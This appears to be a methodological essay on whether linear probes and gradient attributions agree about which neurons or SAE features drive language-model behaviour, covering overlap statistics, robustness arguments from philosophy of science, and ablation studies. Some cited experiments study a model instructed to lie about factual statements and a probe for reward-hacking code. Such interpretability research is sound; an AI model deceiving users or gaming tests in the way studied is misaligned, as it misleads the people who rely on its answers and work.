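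A similar limit applies to short lists. Suppose the gradient and two versions of a probe each produce a list of k components, and the two probe lists have s components in common. A component on the gradient's list can match both probe lists only if it is one of those s, so the gradient's overlaps with the two lists add up to at most k + s and average at most (k + s)/2. The unregularised and most strongly regularised logistic probes that Tiwari and colleagues trained shared only 4 of their top 30 features, so the limit is 17. Cavus and colleagues found lists of ten TriviaQA neurons, two of which typically shared about six, so the limit is about 8.

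Gradient rankings are often unreliable too when they come from few prompts. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the typical prompt's list of components had 88.6% of its members on the task's list, but for neurons the figure was 3.9%. Averaging over more prompts helps. If the reliability on one prompt is r, then over m prompts it is

m·r / (1 + (m − 1)·r),

so a reliability of 0.1 on one prompt becomes 0.92 on 100. Some of this variation may not be noise, however. A model may use different neurons on different prompts, and an average ranking then describes no single prompt well.

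Noise can also raise the overlap if both methods use the same prompts, because an unusual set of statements could push the probe and the gradient towards the same features by chance. To prevent this, researchers can fit the probe on one half of the prompts and calculate the gradients on the other. In their held-out test, Tiwari and colleagues calculated both rankings on one half and ran the ablations on the other, which protects the ablation results from this noise but not the overlap.

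### Voting among several methods

In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) proposed that neurons found by several methods carry more information about a property, and they scored each method by its agreement with the others. They studied three older language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, and properties such as whether a word is a noun. Their "neurons" were the 768 entries of a layer's output vector, rather than the MLP neurons discussed so far.

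They avoided the usual test, which trains a new classifier on the selected neurons. On BERT, a classifier using 100 randomly chosen neurons was 92% accurate, compared with 95% to 98% for the methods' selections. They also rejected Spearman and Kendall correlations for comparing short lists, because these require both rankings to contain the same items.

Instead they used two scores based on the Jaccard index. AvgOverlap is the average Jaccard index between one method's top s neurons and each other method's top s. NeuronVote first combines the methods into a single ranking. Each method gives a neuron s minus its position on the list, and the neurons with the most points form a consensus list. The score is the Jaccard index between the method's own list and this consensus. The results for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over three layers and lists of 10, 30 and 50, were:

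| Method | How it ranks neurons | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | Difference between average activations | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| LCA | Classifier with L1 and L2 penalties | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | Classifier with an L1 penalty | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | Classifier with an L2 penalty | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | Overlap between the words that activate the neuron strongly and the words with the property | 0.156 | 0.365 |
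| Gaussian | Adds neurons one at a time to a classifier that assumes normal distributions | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | None | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Probeless scores 0.269 on AvgOverlap and 0.532 on NeuronVote because other methods can each agree with a different part of its list. Suppose one method picks neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three others pick, in ranked order, 1, 2, 5, 6; 3, 4, 7, 8; and 1, 3, 9, 10. Each of the three shares two neurons with the first method, so every Jaccard index is 2/6 and AvgOverlap is 0.33. But when neurons get points by rank, 1 and 3 get the most, followed by 2 and 4, so the consensus matches the first method's list and NeuronVote is 1. AvgOverlap also includes comparisons with outliers like Gaussian, which have little influence on the consensus.

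Only the closest pairs of methods shared over 60% of their top neurons, although the abstract gives this figure for the methods in general. Probeless and LCA shared 66% in the first layer, and LCA and Lasso up to 64%. Ridge shared at most 29% with any other method. Agreement also depended on the layer. Lasso's NeuronVote score in BERT was 0.545 in layer 6 and 0.395 in layer 12.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods can form a "lobby" that decides the vote. LCA and Lasso are obvious candidates in their study because they differ only in the penalty. None of the six methods uses a gradient of the model's output, and they did not test whether the neurons with the most votes affect what the model does.

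### Comparing directions

Researchers can also skip the lists and compare the probe direction w with the output gradient g, or with another probe's direction. The usual measure is the cosine, which gives every dimension equal importance. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose weighting it by the covariance matrix of the test activations, Σ:

(a · Σb) / √((a · Σa) × (b · Σb)).

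Here a and b are the two probe directions. The numerator is the covariance between the scores a · h and b · h across the data, and the terms under the root are their variances. The weighted cosine is therefore the correlation between the two probes' outputs.

The weighted cosine can differ greatly from the ordinary cosine. For example, if two activation coordinates have variances of 4 and 0.0001, probes with coefficients (0.25, 1.1) and (0.25, −1.1) have an ordinary cosine of −0.90, because their large coefficients on the second coordinate have opposite signs. But that coordinate hardly varies, so the two probes give each example almost the same score, and their weighted cosine is above 0.99.

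Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise true statements in several domains, including logic, fiction and ethics, and tested each probe on the other domains. The weighted cosine between two probes explained 98% of the variation in how well one worked in the other's domain, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Most of the variance in the model's activations lay in fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so the ordinary cosine mostly compared coefficients on directions along which the activations hardly vary. In simulations with five kinds of data, the weighted cosine explained at least 95% of the variation, and the ordinary cosine explained between 1% and 55%.

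These results concern how well probes classify, and a different measure may best predict the effects of interventions. In the two-coordinate example, both probes read the first coordinate, but moving activations along either probe's direction would mostly change the second. Ying and colleagues also found that steering the smaller Llama-3.1-8B along a direction that identified truth in every domain slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers.

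The right weighting for comparing a probe with a gradient depends on which changes to the residual stream matter. The ordinary cosine treats changes in all directions as equally likely. Weighting by Σ tests whether natural differences between prompts raise both the probe's score and the margin, as estimated from g. Replacing Σ with the covariance matrix of the neurons' output vectors v is better suited to predicting the overlap between lists of neurons. It gives the correlation between w · v and g · v across neurons even when the output vectors are not isotropic, provided they average to zero or the covariance is taken around their average.

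The choice of null model also matters when measuring an angle. In the birth-year experiment by Emneby and colleagues, the unregularised probe was at 84.7° to the DAS direction, a cosine of 0.092. In 4,096 isotropic dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the observed cosine is about six standard deviations above chance. Yet swaps along the probe's direction did no better than leaving the model alone. If the random directions were instead drawn to match activations with 100 effective dimensions, the standard deviation would be 0.1, and 84.7° would be unremarkable.

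## How much does agreement add if the methods share assumptions?

Suppose a model has 100,000 weights, and 1% of them affect some behaviour. A probe and a gradient ranking each flag half of these relevant weights and 2% of the irrelevant ones. These invented numbers illustrate when the gradient ranking adds evidence beyond the probe's list.

The probe flags 500 of the 1,000 relevant weights and 1,980 of the 99,000 irrelevant ones, so a flagged weight has a 20% chance of being relevant (500/2,480). If the gradient's mistakes are independent of the probe's, the gradient flags half of the 500 and 2% of the 1,980. Both methods then flag 250 relevant weights and about 40 irrelevant ones, so a weight flagged by both has an 86% chance of being relevant.

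Now suppose that the gradient flags half of the probe's false positives instead of 2% of them. It can still flag 2% of irrelevant weights overall, so its own accuracy need not change. The two lists now share 250 relevant weights and 990 irrelevant ones, so about 20% of the shared weights (250/1,240) are relevant. That is the same proportion as in the probe's list alone, so the agreement adds no evidence.

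| Share of the probe's false positives that the gradient also flags | Weights on both lists | Chance that a shared weight is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 290 | 86% |
| 5% | 349 | 72% |
| 10% | 448 | 56% |
| 25% | 745 | 34% |
| 50% | 1,240 | 20% |
| 80% | 1,834 | 14% |

In general, the odds that a weight is relevant after both flags are the odds after the probe's flag multiplied by

Once a probe has flagged a weight, a gradient method that also flags it multiplies the odds that the weight is causally relevant by P(gradient flags it, given that the probe did and it is relevant) / P(gradient flags it, given that the probe did and it is irrelevant). If shared assumptions lead both methods to flag the same irrelevant weights, the denominator rises. For a given numerator, the ratio then falls toward 1, and agreement adds less evidence.

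If the two methods make independent mistakes, this ratio is 0.5/0.02, or 25. The gradient's flag helps only if the ratio is above 1, meaning that among the weights the probe has flagged, the gradient flags relevant ones more often than irrelevant ones. If the gradient flags 80% of the irrelevant ones, the ratio is below 1, and a second flag makes a weight less likely to be relevant.

When the two methods share more mistakes, their lists overlap more, but the overlap is weaker evidence. Two random lists of 2,480 weights would share about 62. The overlap is 4.7 times that number when the methods' mistakes are independent, and 20 times when the gradient repeats half of the probe's mistakes. A researcher who looked only at this ratio, the enrichment, would take the second case as stronger evidence, even though the agreement there is useless.

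The numerator of the ratio can vary too. If saturation causes the gradient to flag only 10% of the relevant weights that the probe found, a weight that both methods flag has just a 56% chance of being relevant, even if the methods make independent mistakes.

### How the two methods come to share mistakes

The most obvious way for methods to share assumptions is to use the same prompts. Pandere and colleagues studied prompts such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of", which a model can complete from the prompt or from memory. For two of their three model families, 532 of the 764 prompts were about athletes and their sports. An attention head that copies the names of sports but not of cities could score highly under any method that averages over these prompts. The methods would agree about this head, even though it might do nothing when the prompt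 is about a capital city.

Labels can also mislead both methods. Suppose researchers collect true and false statements, and most of the false ones happen to contain "not". A probe can separate the two groups by detecting "not", and neurons that write along the probe's direction will rank highly. If the researchers take the gradient of a loss that rewards the labelled answer, weights that respond to "not" can also score highly, because relying on the word would lower the loss on this dataset. The gradient of the margin between "True" and "False" doesn't use the labels, so it avoids this mistake unless the researchers average it separately over the two groups.

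When both methods rank the same set of candidates, neither can find anything outside it. Tiwari and colleagues used both methods to rank the same SAE features at a single layer. Suppose a model represents truth along a direction u that is missing from the SAE's dictionary. The closest feature responds to formal writing and has a cosine of 0.3 with u. If the probe direction and the output gradient both point along u, the formal-writing feature scores 0.3 on each and may top both lists. Removing it would change the margin a little wherever formal writing activates it, but the agreement would wrongly suggest that the model uses this feature to represent truth.

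A linear probe and a gradient also both rely on linear approximations. Suppose three neurons have activations a, b and c, each equal to 1 or −1, and the margin is M = ab + 0.1c, so the model answers "yes" when a and b have the same sign. Suppose also that all four combinations of a and b are equally common, and that c happens to match the answer on 60% of prompts. A linear probe for the answer gives a and b coefficients of zero, since each is positive equally often for both answers, so c ranks first. The gradient averaged over the prompts also ranks c first. The derivative of M with respect to a is b, which averages to zero, and the derivative with respect to b likewise averages to zero, while the derivative with respect to c is always 0.1. Yet reversing the sign of a changes the margin by 2, and reversing the sign of c changes it by only 0.2. Averaging the absolute values of the gradients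 would correct the gradient ranking here, giving a and b scores of 1.

### When one method picks the candidates for another

If researchers use one method to select what they test with another, some overlap in the results is guaranteed. In their abstract, Pandere and colleagues describe "five independent methods" that agree about which attention heads determine whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. The methods are two gradient scores (one for heads and one for the connections between components), an index of whether a head favours the prompt's answer or the remembered one, ablation, and path patching, which replaces a head's output along particular routes through the network. But the researchers ran ablation and path patching only on heads that they had selected using the gradient scores, and they acknowledge in an appendix that the overlap "is not independent evidence".

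Testing pre-selected heads can still be informative. The rule above concerns only weights that one method has already flagged, so the others don't need testing. How informative the test is depends on whether the later method could have rejected a candidate and how many it did reject.

By this standard, the parts of the study differ a great deal. For 55 of 60 heads, the role index had the sign that the gradient scores implied, and the five exceptions all had weak index values. The index does not depend on the gradient's selection, but it uses the same prompts and pair of answers. Most of the heads are also close enough to the output that some of this agreement is probably automatic.

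Path patching ranked the top 20 heads in a similar order to the gradient scores, with Spearman correlations of 0.62 to 0.85 across the six models. Pandere and colleagues report that none of these correlations is statistically significant alone, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.42. Those p-values are hard to reconcile with the correlations, since even 0.62 across 20 heads would normally have a p-value below 0.01.

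Ablation was the test best able to disprove the gradient scores, and it gave the strongest evidence for them. Suppressing the five heads most associated with the prompt's answer made the original Gemma model follow the false statement 83 percentage points less often. The drops were 41 points for Qwen and 31 for Llama. Suppressing random sets of five heads from the same half of the network changed the rate by 3 points or less on average. The selected heads had a larger effect than any of ten random sets in all six models, although the effects were smaller in the instruction-tuned versions. Heads associated with the remembered answer had smaller effects, exceeding those of all the random sets in only four models.

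Counting agreements as evidence also requires them to be independent. Pandere and colleagues ran six interventions on each of six models, found that all 36 effects had the predicted sign, and put the probability of this happening by chance at about 2⁻³⁶. That calculation assumes the 36 results are independent. But the six interventions on each model strengthen or weaken the same two groups of heads, and the original and tuned versions of a model share most of these heads. If each group succeeded or failed as a whole within each model family, there would be only six independent results, and the probability would be 1/64.

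This dependence is weaker when researchers use one method to tune another, as Emneby and colleagues did when they chose their ridge penalty by its intervention loss.

### Robustness and rival explanations

Philosophers of science call a result robust if several different methods produce it. The idea's best-known slogan, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", comes from the biologist Richard Levins. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), he proposed studying a problem with several models that made different simplifications. If they all led to the same result, it probably didn't depend on the simplifications.

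*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) extended this to measurements, experiments and theories, and supported it with a simple calculation. If m methods fail independently, each with probability p, they all fail together with probability pᵐ. Three such methods that each fail 20% of the time would all fail together only 0.8% of the time.

The chance that both methods flag an irrelevant weight differs from the chance that a weight they both flag is irrelevant. In the example with 100,000 weights, an irrelevant weight has only a 0.04% chance of getting two independent flags, but irrelevant weights are so common that they still make up 14% of the weights that both methods flag.

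Wimsatt also warned that robustness can be an illusion, using a case from evolutionary biology. Group selection is the idea that evolution can favour traits because they help some groups outlast or outreproduce others. By the late 1970s, twelve mathematical models of it had appeared, and almost all implied that it would rarely matter. The biologist Michael Wade then tested it on laboratory populations of flour beetles and found that it could overpower selection among individuals. He went back to the models and found five unrealistic assumptions that many of them shared, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model included at least three of these assumptions, and five models included all five. One assumption was that groups could differ in how long they survived but not in how fast they reproduced.

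Wimsatt blames the agreement among these models on simplifying habits common to the whole field. A shared wish to dismiss group selection doesn't explain it, because some of the people who built the models were sympathetic to the idea. Agreement between probes and gradients raises a similar worry, since one research group usually chooses the prompts, the layer and the units for both.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that the models in Levins's procedure cannot be independent. Levins required them to share a biological assumption, so a result from one model makes the same result from another more likely. Orzack and Sober also argued that deriving a result from several models adds no new observations.

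Agreement between probes and gradients can still be evidence despite the objection about independence. In the favourable case at the start of this section, the gradient flags 2.5% of all weights but 12% of those on the probe's list, because both methods tend to find relevant weights. The two flags are therefore far from independent overall, though they are independent among relevant weights and among irrelevant weights taken separately. Probes and gradients also measure an actual network, so a gradient can supply new data, which another derivation from shared assumptions cannot.

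Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that even this conditional independence is the wrong requirement, because good scientific uses of robustness often lack it. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid. In 1827 Robert Brown saw it in pollen grains from one plant and wondered whether their unusual shape caused it. He ruled that out when pollen from other plants moved too. He then saw the same motion in powdered minerals, which ruled out a force peculiar to living matter.

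These experiments were nearly identical and could have shared many errors, but they were valuable because each one changed the feature that some rival explanation relied on. Schupbach's account covers cases where a hypothesis and a rival can both explain a result. A new method supports the hypothesis if it gives the same result, as the hypothesis predicts, and the rival predicts a different one. For the weights that the rival describes, the numerator of the earlier ratio is then close to 1 and the denominator close to 0.

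Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts this account for experiments like those on Brownian motion but doubts that it covers most comparisons between models. If several epidemic models predict that a policy will work, the policy's effectiveness explains their predictions only if the models are also adequate. Harris makes the same point about a bathroom scale, whose reading depends on how heavy the person is and on whether the scale works. Likewise, a high gradient score reflects a weight's importance only if the first-order estimate is adequate, which it is not for a saturated weight or one with a backup.

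For a neuron that ranks highly on a truth probe, the hypothesis of interest is that it affects the answer through the information about truth that it writes. The rivals fare differently when the neuron also has a high gradient score:

| Rival explanation | Would it also predict a high gradient score? | What could rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers ignore what the neuron writes | No | The gradient score |
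| The neuron has a long output vector | Yes, if both scores depend on length | Comparing it with neurons of the same size |
| The labels follow the word "not" | Yes, if the loss uses the same labels | Statements where "not" is equally common among true and false ones |
| The neuron changes the answer by writing about topic or grammar | Yes | Changing only the part of its output that lies along the probe direction |

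The gradient rules out only the first rival explanation. Repeating the gradient calculation with a slightly different formula would not rule out the other three. But running the same two methods on one new set of statements might rule out the problem with "not".

Menon argues in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that lines of evidence can rest on different materials, assumptions or theories without being probabilistically independent. If so, the differences between probes and gradients aren't enough to show that they provide independent evidence.

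### Comparing two behaviours

Psychologists faced a version of this problem when they tried to measure personality. Two tests of honesty might agree because both measure honesty, or because both give higher scores to people who describe themselves favorably. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that separating these explanations requires measuring at least two traits with at least two methods.

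They set four requirements. Two methods that measure the same trait should agree substantially, which they called convergent validity. This agreement should be stronger than when the two methods measure different traits, and stronger than the agreement between one method's measurements of different traits. The relationships among the traits should also follow the same pattern whichever methods one uses. The last three requirements concern discriminant validity, the ability to tell traits apart.

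Some established tests did badly in Campbell and Fiske's examples. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and "school drive", and also took a word-association test. The ratings of the four traits correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but the ratings and the test correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 when they measured the same trait. The children's ratings apparently reflected a general impression of each classmate far more than the four separate traits.

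For probes and gradients, behaviours take the place of traits. Suppose that researchers train one probe for truth and another for toxicity. They also compute the gradient of the margin between "True" and "False", and of the margin between an insult and a neutral word. Each method ranks 10,000 neurons for each behaviour, and the researchers compare the top 100, where random lists would share one. Two invented sets of results might look like this:

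| Lists compared | Neurons shared, model A | Neurons shared, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth probe and truth gradient | 40 | 40 |
| Toxicity probe and toxicity gradient | 35 | 35 |
| Truth probe and toxicity gradient | 5 | 38 |
| Toxicity probe and truth gradient | 6 | 36 |
| Truth probe and toxicity probe | 10 | 60 |
| Truth gradient and toxicity gradient | 20 | 70 |

A researcher who studied only truth would find that the probe's and gradient's lists overlap 40 times as much as expected by chance in both models. In model A, these two lists overlap with each other much more than either does with any list for toxicity. In model B, the truth probe's list overlaps with the toxicity gradient's almost as much as with the truth gradient's, so most of the overlap must come from something unrelated to truth, such as large neurons that rank highly for everything.

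Comparing matching pairs with mismatched ones is useful even if the methods share some assumptions. Campbell and Fiske point out that shared method effects raise all the correlations between two methods, including those for different traits. If neuron size added about 15 neurons to each overlap between a probe and a gradient in model A, the matching pairs would still overlap much more than the mismatched ones. Campbell and Fiske thought this relative evidence might be all that researchers could hope for in practice.

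Comparing truth with confidence would be a harder and more informative test than comparing truth with toxicity, because truth and toxicity are easy to tell apart. But if a model really does use the same neurons for both behaviours in a comparison, a large overlap between mismatched lists would be correct, and the test would wrongly count it against the methods. Later researchers have fitted statistical models that try to separate the contributions of traits and methods, but according to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, these models often fail to converge, and there is no consensus on how to specify them.

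Li and Subramani's results show that attribution methods can fail the test on whole components. Integrated gradients' lists for different tasks overlapped more than two methods' lists for the same task. For probes and gradients, Tiwari and colleagues measured only one entry in the table, the overlap between the truth probe and the truth gradient.

Mechanistic Validity, a website of criteria for interpretability research, applies Campbell and Fiske's test to circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. Its pages on this subject name no author. They treat agreement between two gradient-based methods as weak evidence because both methods assume linearity, a concern similar to the one Fan and colleagues had about a "lobby" of methods. The site's formula compares two methods' agreement on the same task with their agreement across different tasks, but its worked example uses only one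 method for the comparison across tasks. Model B shows why both comparisons are worth reporting.

The site's page on convergent validity, *Criterion C5*, calls for methods from different "evidence families", such as causal and structural, and suggests a Jaccard index of at least 0.5 for circuits of up to 20 components. A fixed threshold can favor agreement that comes from shared mistakes. In the example with 100,000 weights, the Jaccard index is 0.33 when the gradient repeats half of the probe's mistakes. It is only 0.06 when the mistakes are independent, even though a weight selected by both methods is then 86% likely to be relevant.

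### What disagreement can mean

When the methods make independent mistakes, a weight that only the probe flags has an 11% chance of being relevant, down from 20% based on the probe alone. When the gradient flags half of the probe's false positives and half of its true positives, the chance stays at 20% whether or not the gradient also flags the weight.

*Criterion C5* describes a more extreme disagreement. Attribution patching and an analysis of the model's weights selected almost entirely different components for a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects, with a Jaccard index near zero. Mechanistic Validity treats this as a finding to investigate and lists three possible explanations: one method is wrong, the methods detect different real properties, or the name of the circuit is too vague to identify one thing.

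A probe and a gradient can disagree for any of these reasons. Missing a saturated neuron is an error if the gradient is meant to predict the effect of removing that neuron, and integrated gradients should correct this error. But both methods are right about the unused i + j unit in Geiger and colleagues' network, so improving either method would not make them agree.

The phrase "the weights responsible for truth" is vague, which causes problems when a model is instructed to answer deceptively, as in the main experiment by Tiwari and colleagues. It could mean the weights that represent whether a statement is true, or those that determine whether the model answers "True". A neuron that represents the instruction to deceive might strongly affect the answer and so rank highly by gradient. But the same instruction comes with every statement, so the neuron may not help a probe distinguish true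 statements from false ones. Both methods' lists would then be correct, even though only the gradient's includes the neuron.

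## Do components on both lists affect behaviour more?

Researchers can test whether components on both lists affect behaviour more by removing them, removing an equal number that rank highly on only one list, and comparing the effects on the model's output. No published study appears to have done this with a language model's individual parameters, but two have made similar comparisons using the features of an SAE or a related kind of network. In both, shared features affected the output more than features identified only by the probe. Their results differ on whether shared features also had a larger effect than features chosen only for their effect on the output.

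### Ablating SAE features

Tiwari and colleagues instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly about factual statements. The statements covered six topics, including cities, inventors and Spanish translations, and each topic had an affirmative and a negated version. Despite the instruction to lie, the probe direction at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

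The shared set contains SAE features near the top of both the probe and gradient rankings. Ablating a feature meant subtracting its activation times its direction from h and letting the later layers run as usual. An answer counted as flipped if the margin between "True" and "False" changed sign. The model still answered "True" or "False" after every ablation, so the flips were not caused by garbled output.

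Each set in the table has 16 features, and the figures are averages over five runs of 600 statements.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by probe alignment and activation | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| Shared set | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Top of the gradient ranking | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the whole probe direction from h flipped 18.1% of answers.

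The random set is a weak control because most SAE features are inactive on any given token, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. A fairer comparison would use random features that were active as often as the shared ones.

The shared set's advantage shrinks when the rankings and the ablations use different statements. In the held-out test, which used 800 statements for ranking and another 800 for ablation, removing 28 shared features flipped 12.2% of answers. Removing 28 "probe-only" features, which rank highly by probe but not by gradient, flipped 8.5%. Without the split, removing 23 shared features flipped 10.5%, and removing 23 probe-only features flipped 5.9%. The held-out gap of 3.7 points is about 2.4 standard errors, treating the two rates as independent. Agreement therefore probably does help identify features that affect answers, but by less than the difference in the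 table.

### Is the intersection better than the sum of its parts?

Shared features flip about twice as many answers as either ranking's top features. A rough calculation suggests that each method contributes a little, rather than that the two together find something neither finds alone. The probe's top features flip 5.3 percentage points more answers than random features do, and the gradient's top features flip 4.6 points more. Adding both gains to the random rate gives 10.7%, not far below the shared set's 12.1%, which had a standard deviation of 1.0 points across the five runs. If each method instead multiplied the random rate, the prediction would be about 41%.

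Tiwari and colleagues did not make this calculation, and their sets differ in more than selection method. The single-method sets contain the top 16 features on each list, but finding 16 shared features requires going past the top 100 on both. If a feature's effect declines with its rank, features that far down should flip fewer than 10.7% of answers, and more of the shared set's effect could be attributed to agreement. The two top-16 sets also have two features in common, so neither shows the effect of one method alone. A factorial design, with separate groups of features for each combination of high and low scores, would avoid both problems.

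The flip rate can miss important features. In a run with 800 statements, the model answered "True" to 710 of them before any ablation. A set whose removal pushed the model towards "True" could therefore flip at most the other 90 answers, or 11%, however strong its effect.

Both rankings use absolute values, so they can also include features that cancel one another. Removing the top 96 shared features flipped 31% of answers, but removing all 126 flipped only 10%, because many of the last 30 pushed the margin the other way. The gradient's top 16 may also have cancelled one another. If removing half of them lowered the margin and removing the other half raised it by the same amount, ablating them together would change few answers even if every one mattered. Measuring the average change in margin from removing each feature separately would help show whether this happened.

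### The role of activation

Tiwari and colleagues found the most effective set of 16 features by optimisation rather than by agreement between the two rankings. They gave each feature a weight between 0 and 1, then tuned the weights so that as few features as possible reproduced the probe's score. A feature contributes its activation times w · d to that score, so it must be both active and aligned with the probe to get a high weight. The resulting set shared only three features with the top 16 by alignment alone and flipped nearly three times as many answers, without using any gradient of the model's answer. Much of the probe ranking's weakness therefore seems to come from ignoring activation.

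The shared set may work well because the output is more sensitive to the directions in which its features write. Tiwari and colleagues suggest instead that the intersection keeps features that are both active and aligned, but their own measurements make this unlikely. Neither ranking takes activation into account, and the gradient ranking is almost unrelated to average activation. Removing the shared set took away 5.7% of the length of h, compared with 13.9% for the probe's top 16, so the shared features contributed less to the residual stream.

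They did not test activation times gradient, so the result for the gradient's top features is weak evidence about how well a better gradient method would do. Attribution patching is an especially relevant alternative. As *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it gives a neuron a high score if its activation differs between two inputs and the model's prediction is sensitive to that difference. If one input is a true statement and the other is false, the activation difference is close to the difference between class averages that the Probeless method uses to rank neurons. Attribution patching therefore already combines a probe-like score with a gradient.

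Research on neurons also suggests that activation matters. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of MLP neurons that do the same job on many prompts. For each prompt, they multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the log probability of the model's top prediction, and used the absolute value of the product as the neuron's score. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and grouped neurons that were often selected on the same prompts.

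A group counted as explaining a prompt if three conditions held within some set of layers. Removing the group had to change the model's predictions substantially, as did removing all the MLP neurons in those layers. Keeping the group while removing the rest had to leave the predictions nearly unchanged. For the last two conditions, a few neurons that score highly on a large share of prompts were not removed. Shilov and colleagues repeated the procedure with other scores and measured how many of about 850,000 prompts the resulting groups explained.

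| Score used to select neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Groups with shuffled members | 2.91% |

The same additive calculation gives a different result here. The rate for gradient alone plus the rate for activation alone, minus the shuffled rate, is 6.1%, well below the actual 9.94%. The combination should do better than the sum, because removing a neuron matters only if the neuron is active and the output is sensitive to it.

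The experiment involves no probe, so it supports combining activation with a gradient rather than combining a probe with a gradient. The percentages also depend on how well the grouping works, so they don't measure only the quality of the neuron rankings.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compares probe-selected neurons with highly active ones in GPT-2 and a Llama 3 model. On a dataset of emotions, erasing the 30% of neurons with the highest activations harmed performance on the target concept more than erasing the 30% chosen by a probe. Erasing the most active neurons also removes more of the model's total activity, which could explain part of the difference.

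### Which answers changed

Almost all the flips in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment went from "True" to "False". In the run with 800 statements, removing the shared set changed 86 answers in that direction and only 4 in the other. This is partly because the model answered "True" more often to begin with. The removal flipped 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones.

The ablation lowered the model's accuracy from 40.3% to 33.0%, so it didn't make the model more honest. The drop implies that between 70 and 74 of the 86 flips from "True" to "False" occurred on true statements, where the model had given the correct answer despite its instructions. Removing the shared features therefore mostly made the model follow the instruction to lie.

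If half of the 800 statements were true, the ablation flipped about 23% of the "True" answers on true statements and about 4% of those on false statements. We would expect this pattern if the shared features were active mainly on true statements and pushed the model towards "True". But it could also arise if the ablation lowered the margin equally on every statement and the margins were already smaller on true statements. Comparing the average change in margin on true and false statements would distinguish these explanations.

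The effect also varied by topic. In a sample of 70 statements from each of the twelve categories, removing the shared set flipped 24% of answers about translations and 19% about inventors. It flipped no answers about animal classes or to negated statements about inventors. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the margins in the last two categories may have been too large for a small ablation to change the answer.

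It is less clear that the shared features affect the answer through the information the probe detects. Tiwari and colleagues say that the shared set "recovers two-thirds" of the effect of removing the probe direction, because removing the set flips 12.1% of answers and removing the direction flips 18.1%. But removing the set shifts the probe's score by only 4.9%, whereas removing the direction eliminates it. If flips were proportional to the change along the probe direction, a 4.9% shift would flip less than 1% of answers. A small shift could cause most of the flips if the effect levels off quickly, but removing 54 shared features flipped 26.9% of answers, more than removing the entire direction did.

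The simplest explanation is that much of the shared set's effect comes from parts of the feature directions perpendicular to the probe direction. Removing only the part of each feature along the probe direction would test this.

These results also depend on how well the SAE represents the probe's information. For Gemma, the SAE's reconstruction of h had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with h. Tiwari and colleagues tried the same method on a Qwen3-8B probe that detects code written to pass visible tests without solving the problem. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of that probe's score. Removing 50 selected features changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on reconstructed activations, but only 2.1% on the original activations. They concluded that features from this SAE could not explain the probe, so their behavioural evidence comes from one model, one layer, one SAE and one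 task.

### Features that affect the next token

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) compared features that contribute to a probe's score with features that contribute to the model's next token, and found a different order. The paper used cross-layer transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP blocks from a small number of active features. A feature in one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers.

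For each prompt, Palit and colleagues traced how the features influenced the probe's score and, separately, the score of the model's most likely next token. For each score, they listed the features that together accounted for 80% of the estimated effect. They held attention patterns and other non-linear parts of the calculation fixed, so both lists rely on the same linear approximation. They then removed the features on only the probe's list, only the next-token list, or both lists. The table gives the share of prompts on which the most likely next token changed, with the approximate number of features removed in brackets.

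| Model | Property | Probe only | Both lists | Next token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Toxicity | 0% (190) | 38% (166) | 100% (347) |
| Gemma-2-2B | Sentiment | 0% (203) | 30% (174) | 100% (394) |
| Gemma-2-2B | Reasoning | 0% (130) | 17% (195) | 92% (539) |
| Gemma-2-2B | Truthfulness | 25% (168) | 67% (190) | 100% (297) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Toxicity | 0% (244) | 78% (169) | 100% (203) |
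| Llama-3.2-1B | Sentiment | 0% (168) | 25% (112) | 100% (289) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Reasoning | 0% (115) | 58% (206) | 100% (372) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Truthfulness | 0% (11) | 17% (12) | 100% (359) |

Features on both lists had more effect than those on only the probe's list in all eight comparisons, but less than those on only the next-token list. Both studies suggest that it helps to check which components on a probe's list also affect the output. Their results conflict on whether to use a probe to narrow down a list of components that affect the output.

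Set size may explain part of the disagreement. The next-token set was larger than the shared set in every comparison, and Palit and colleagues did not match the sizes or remove random features as a control. But size cannot easily explain the toxicity result for Llama, where removing 203 next-token features changed every prediction and removing 169 shared features changed 78%.

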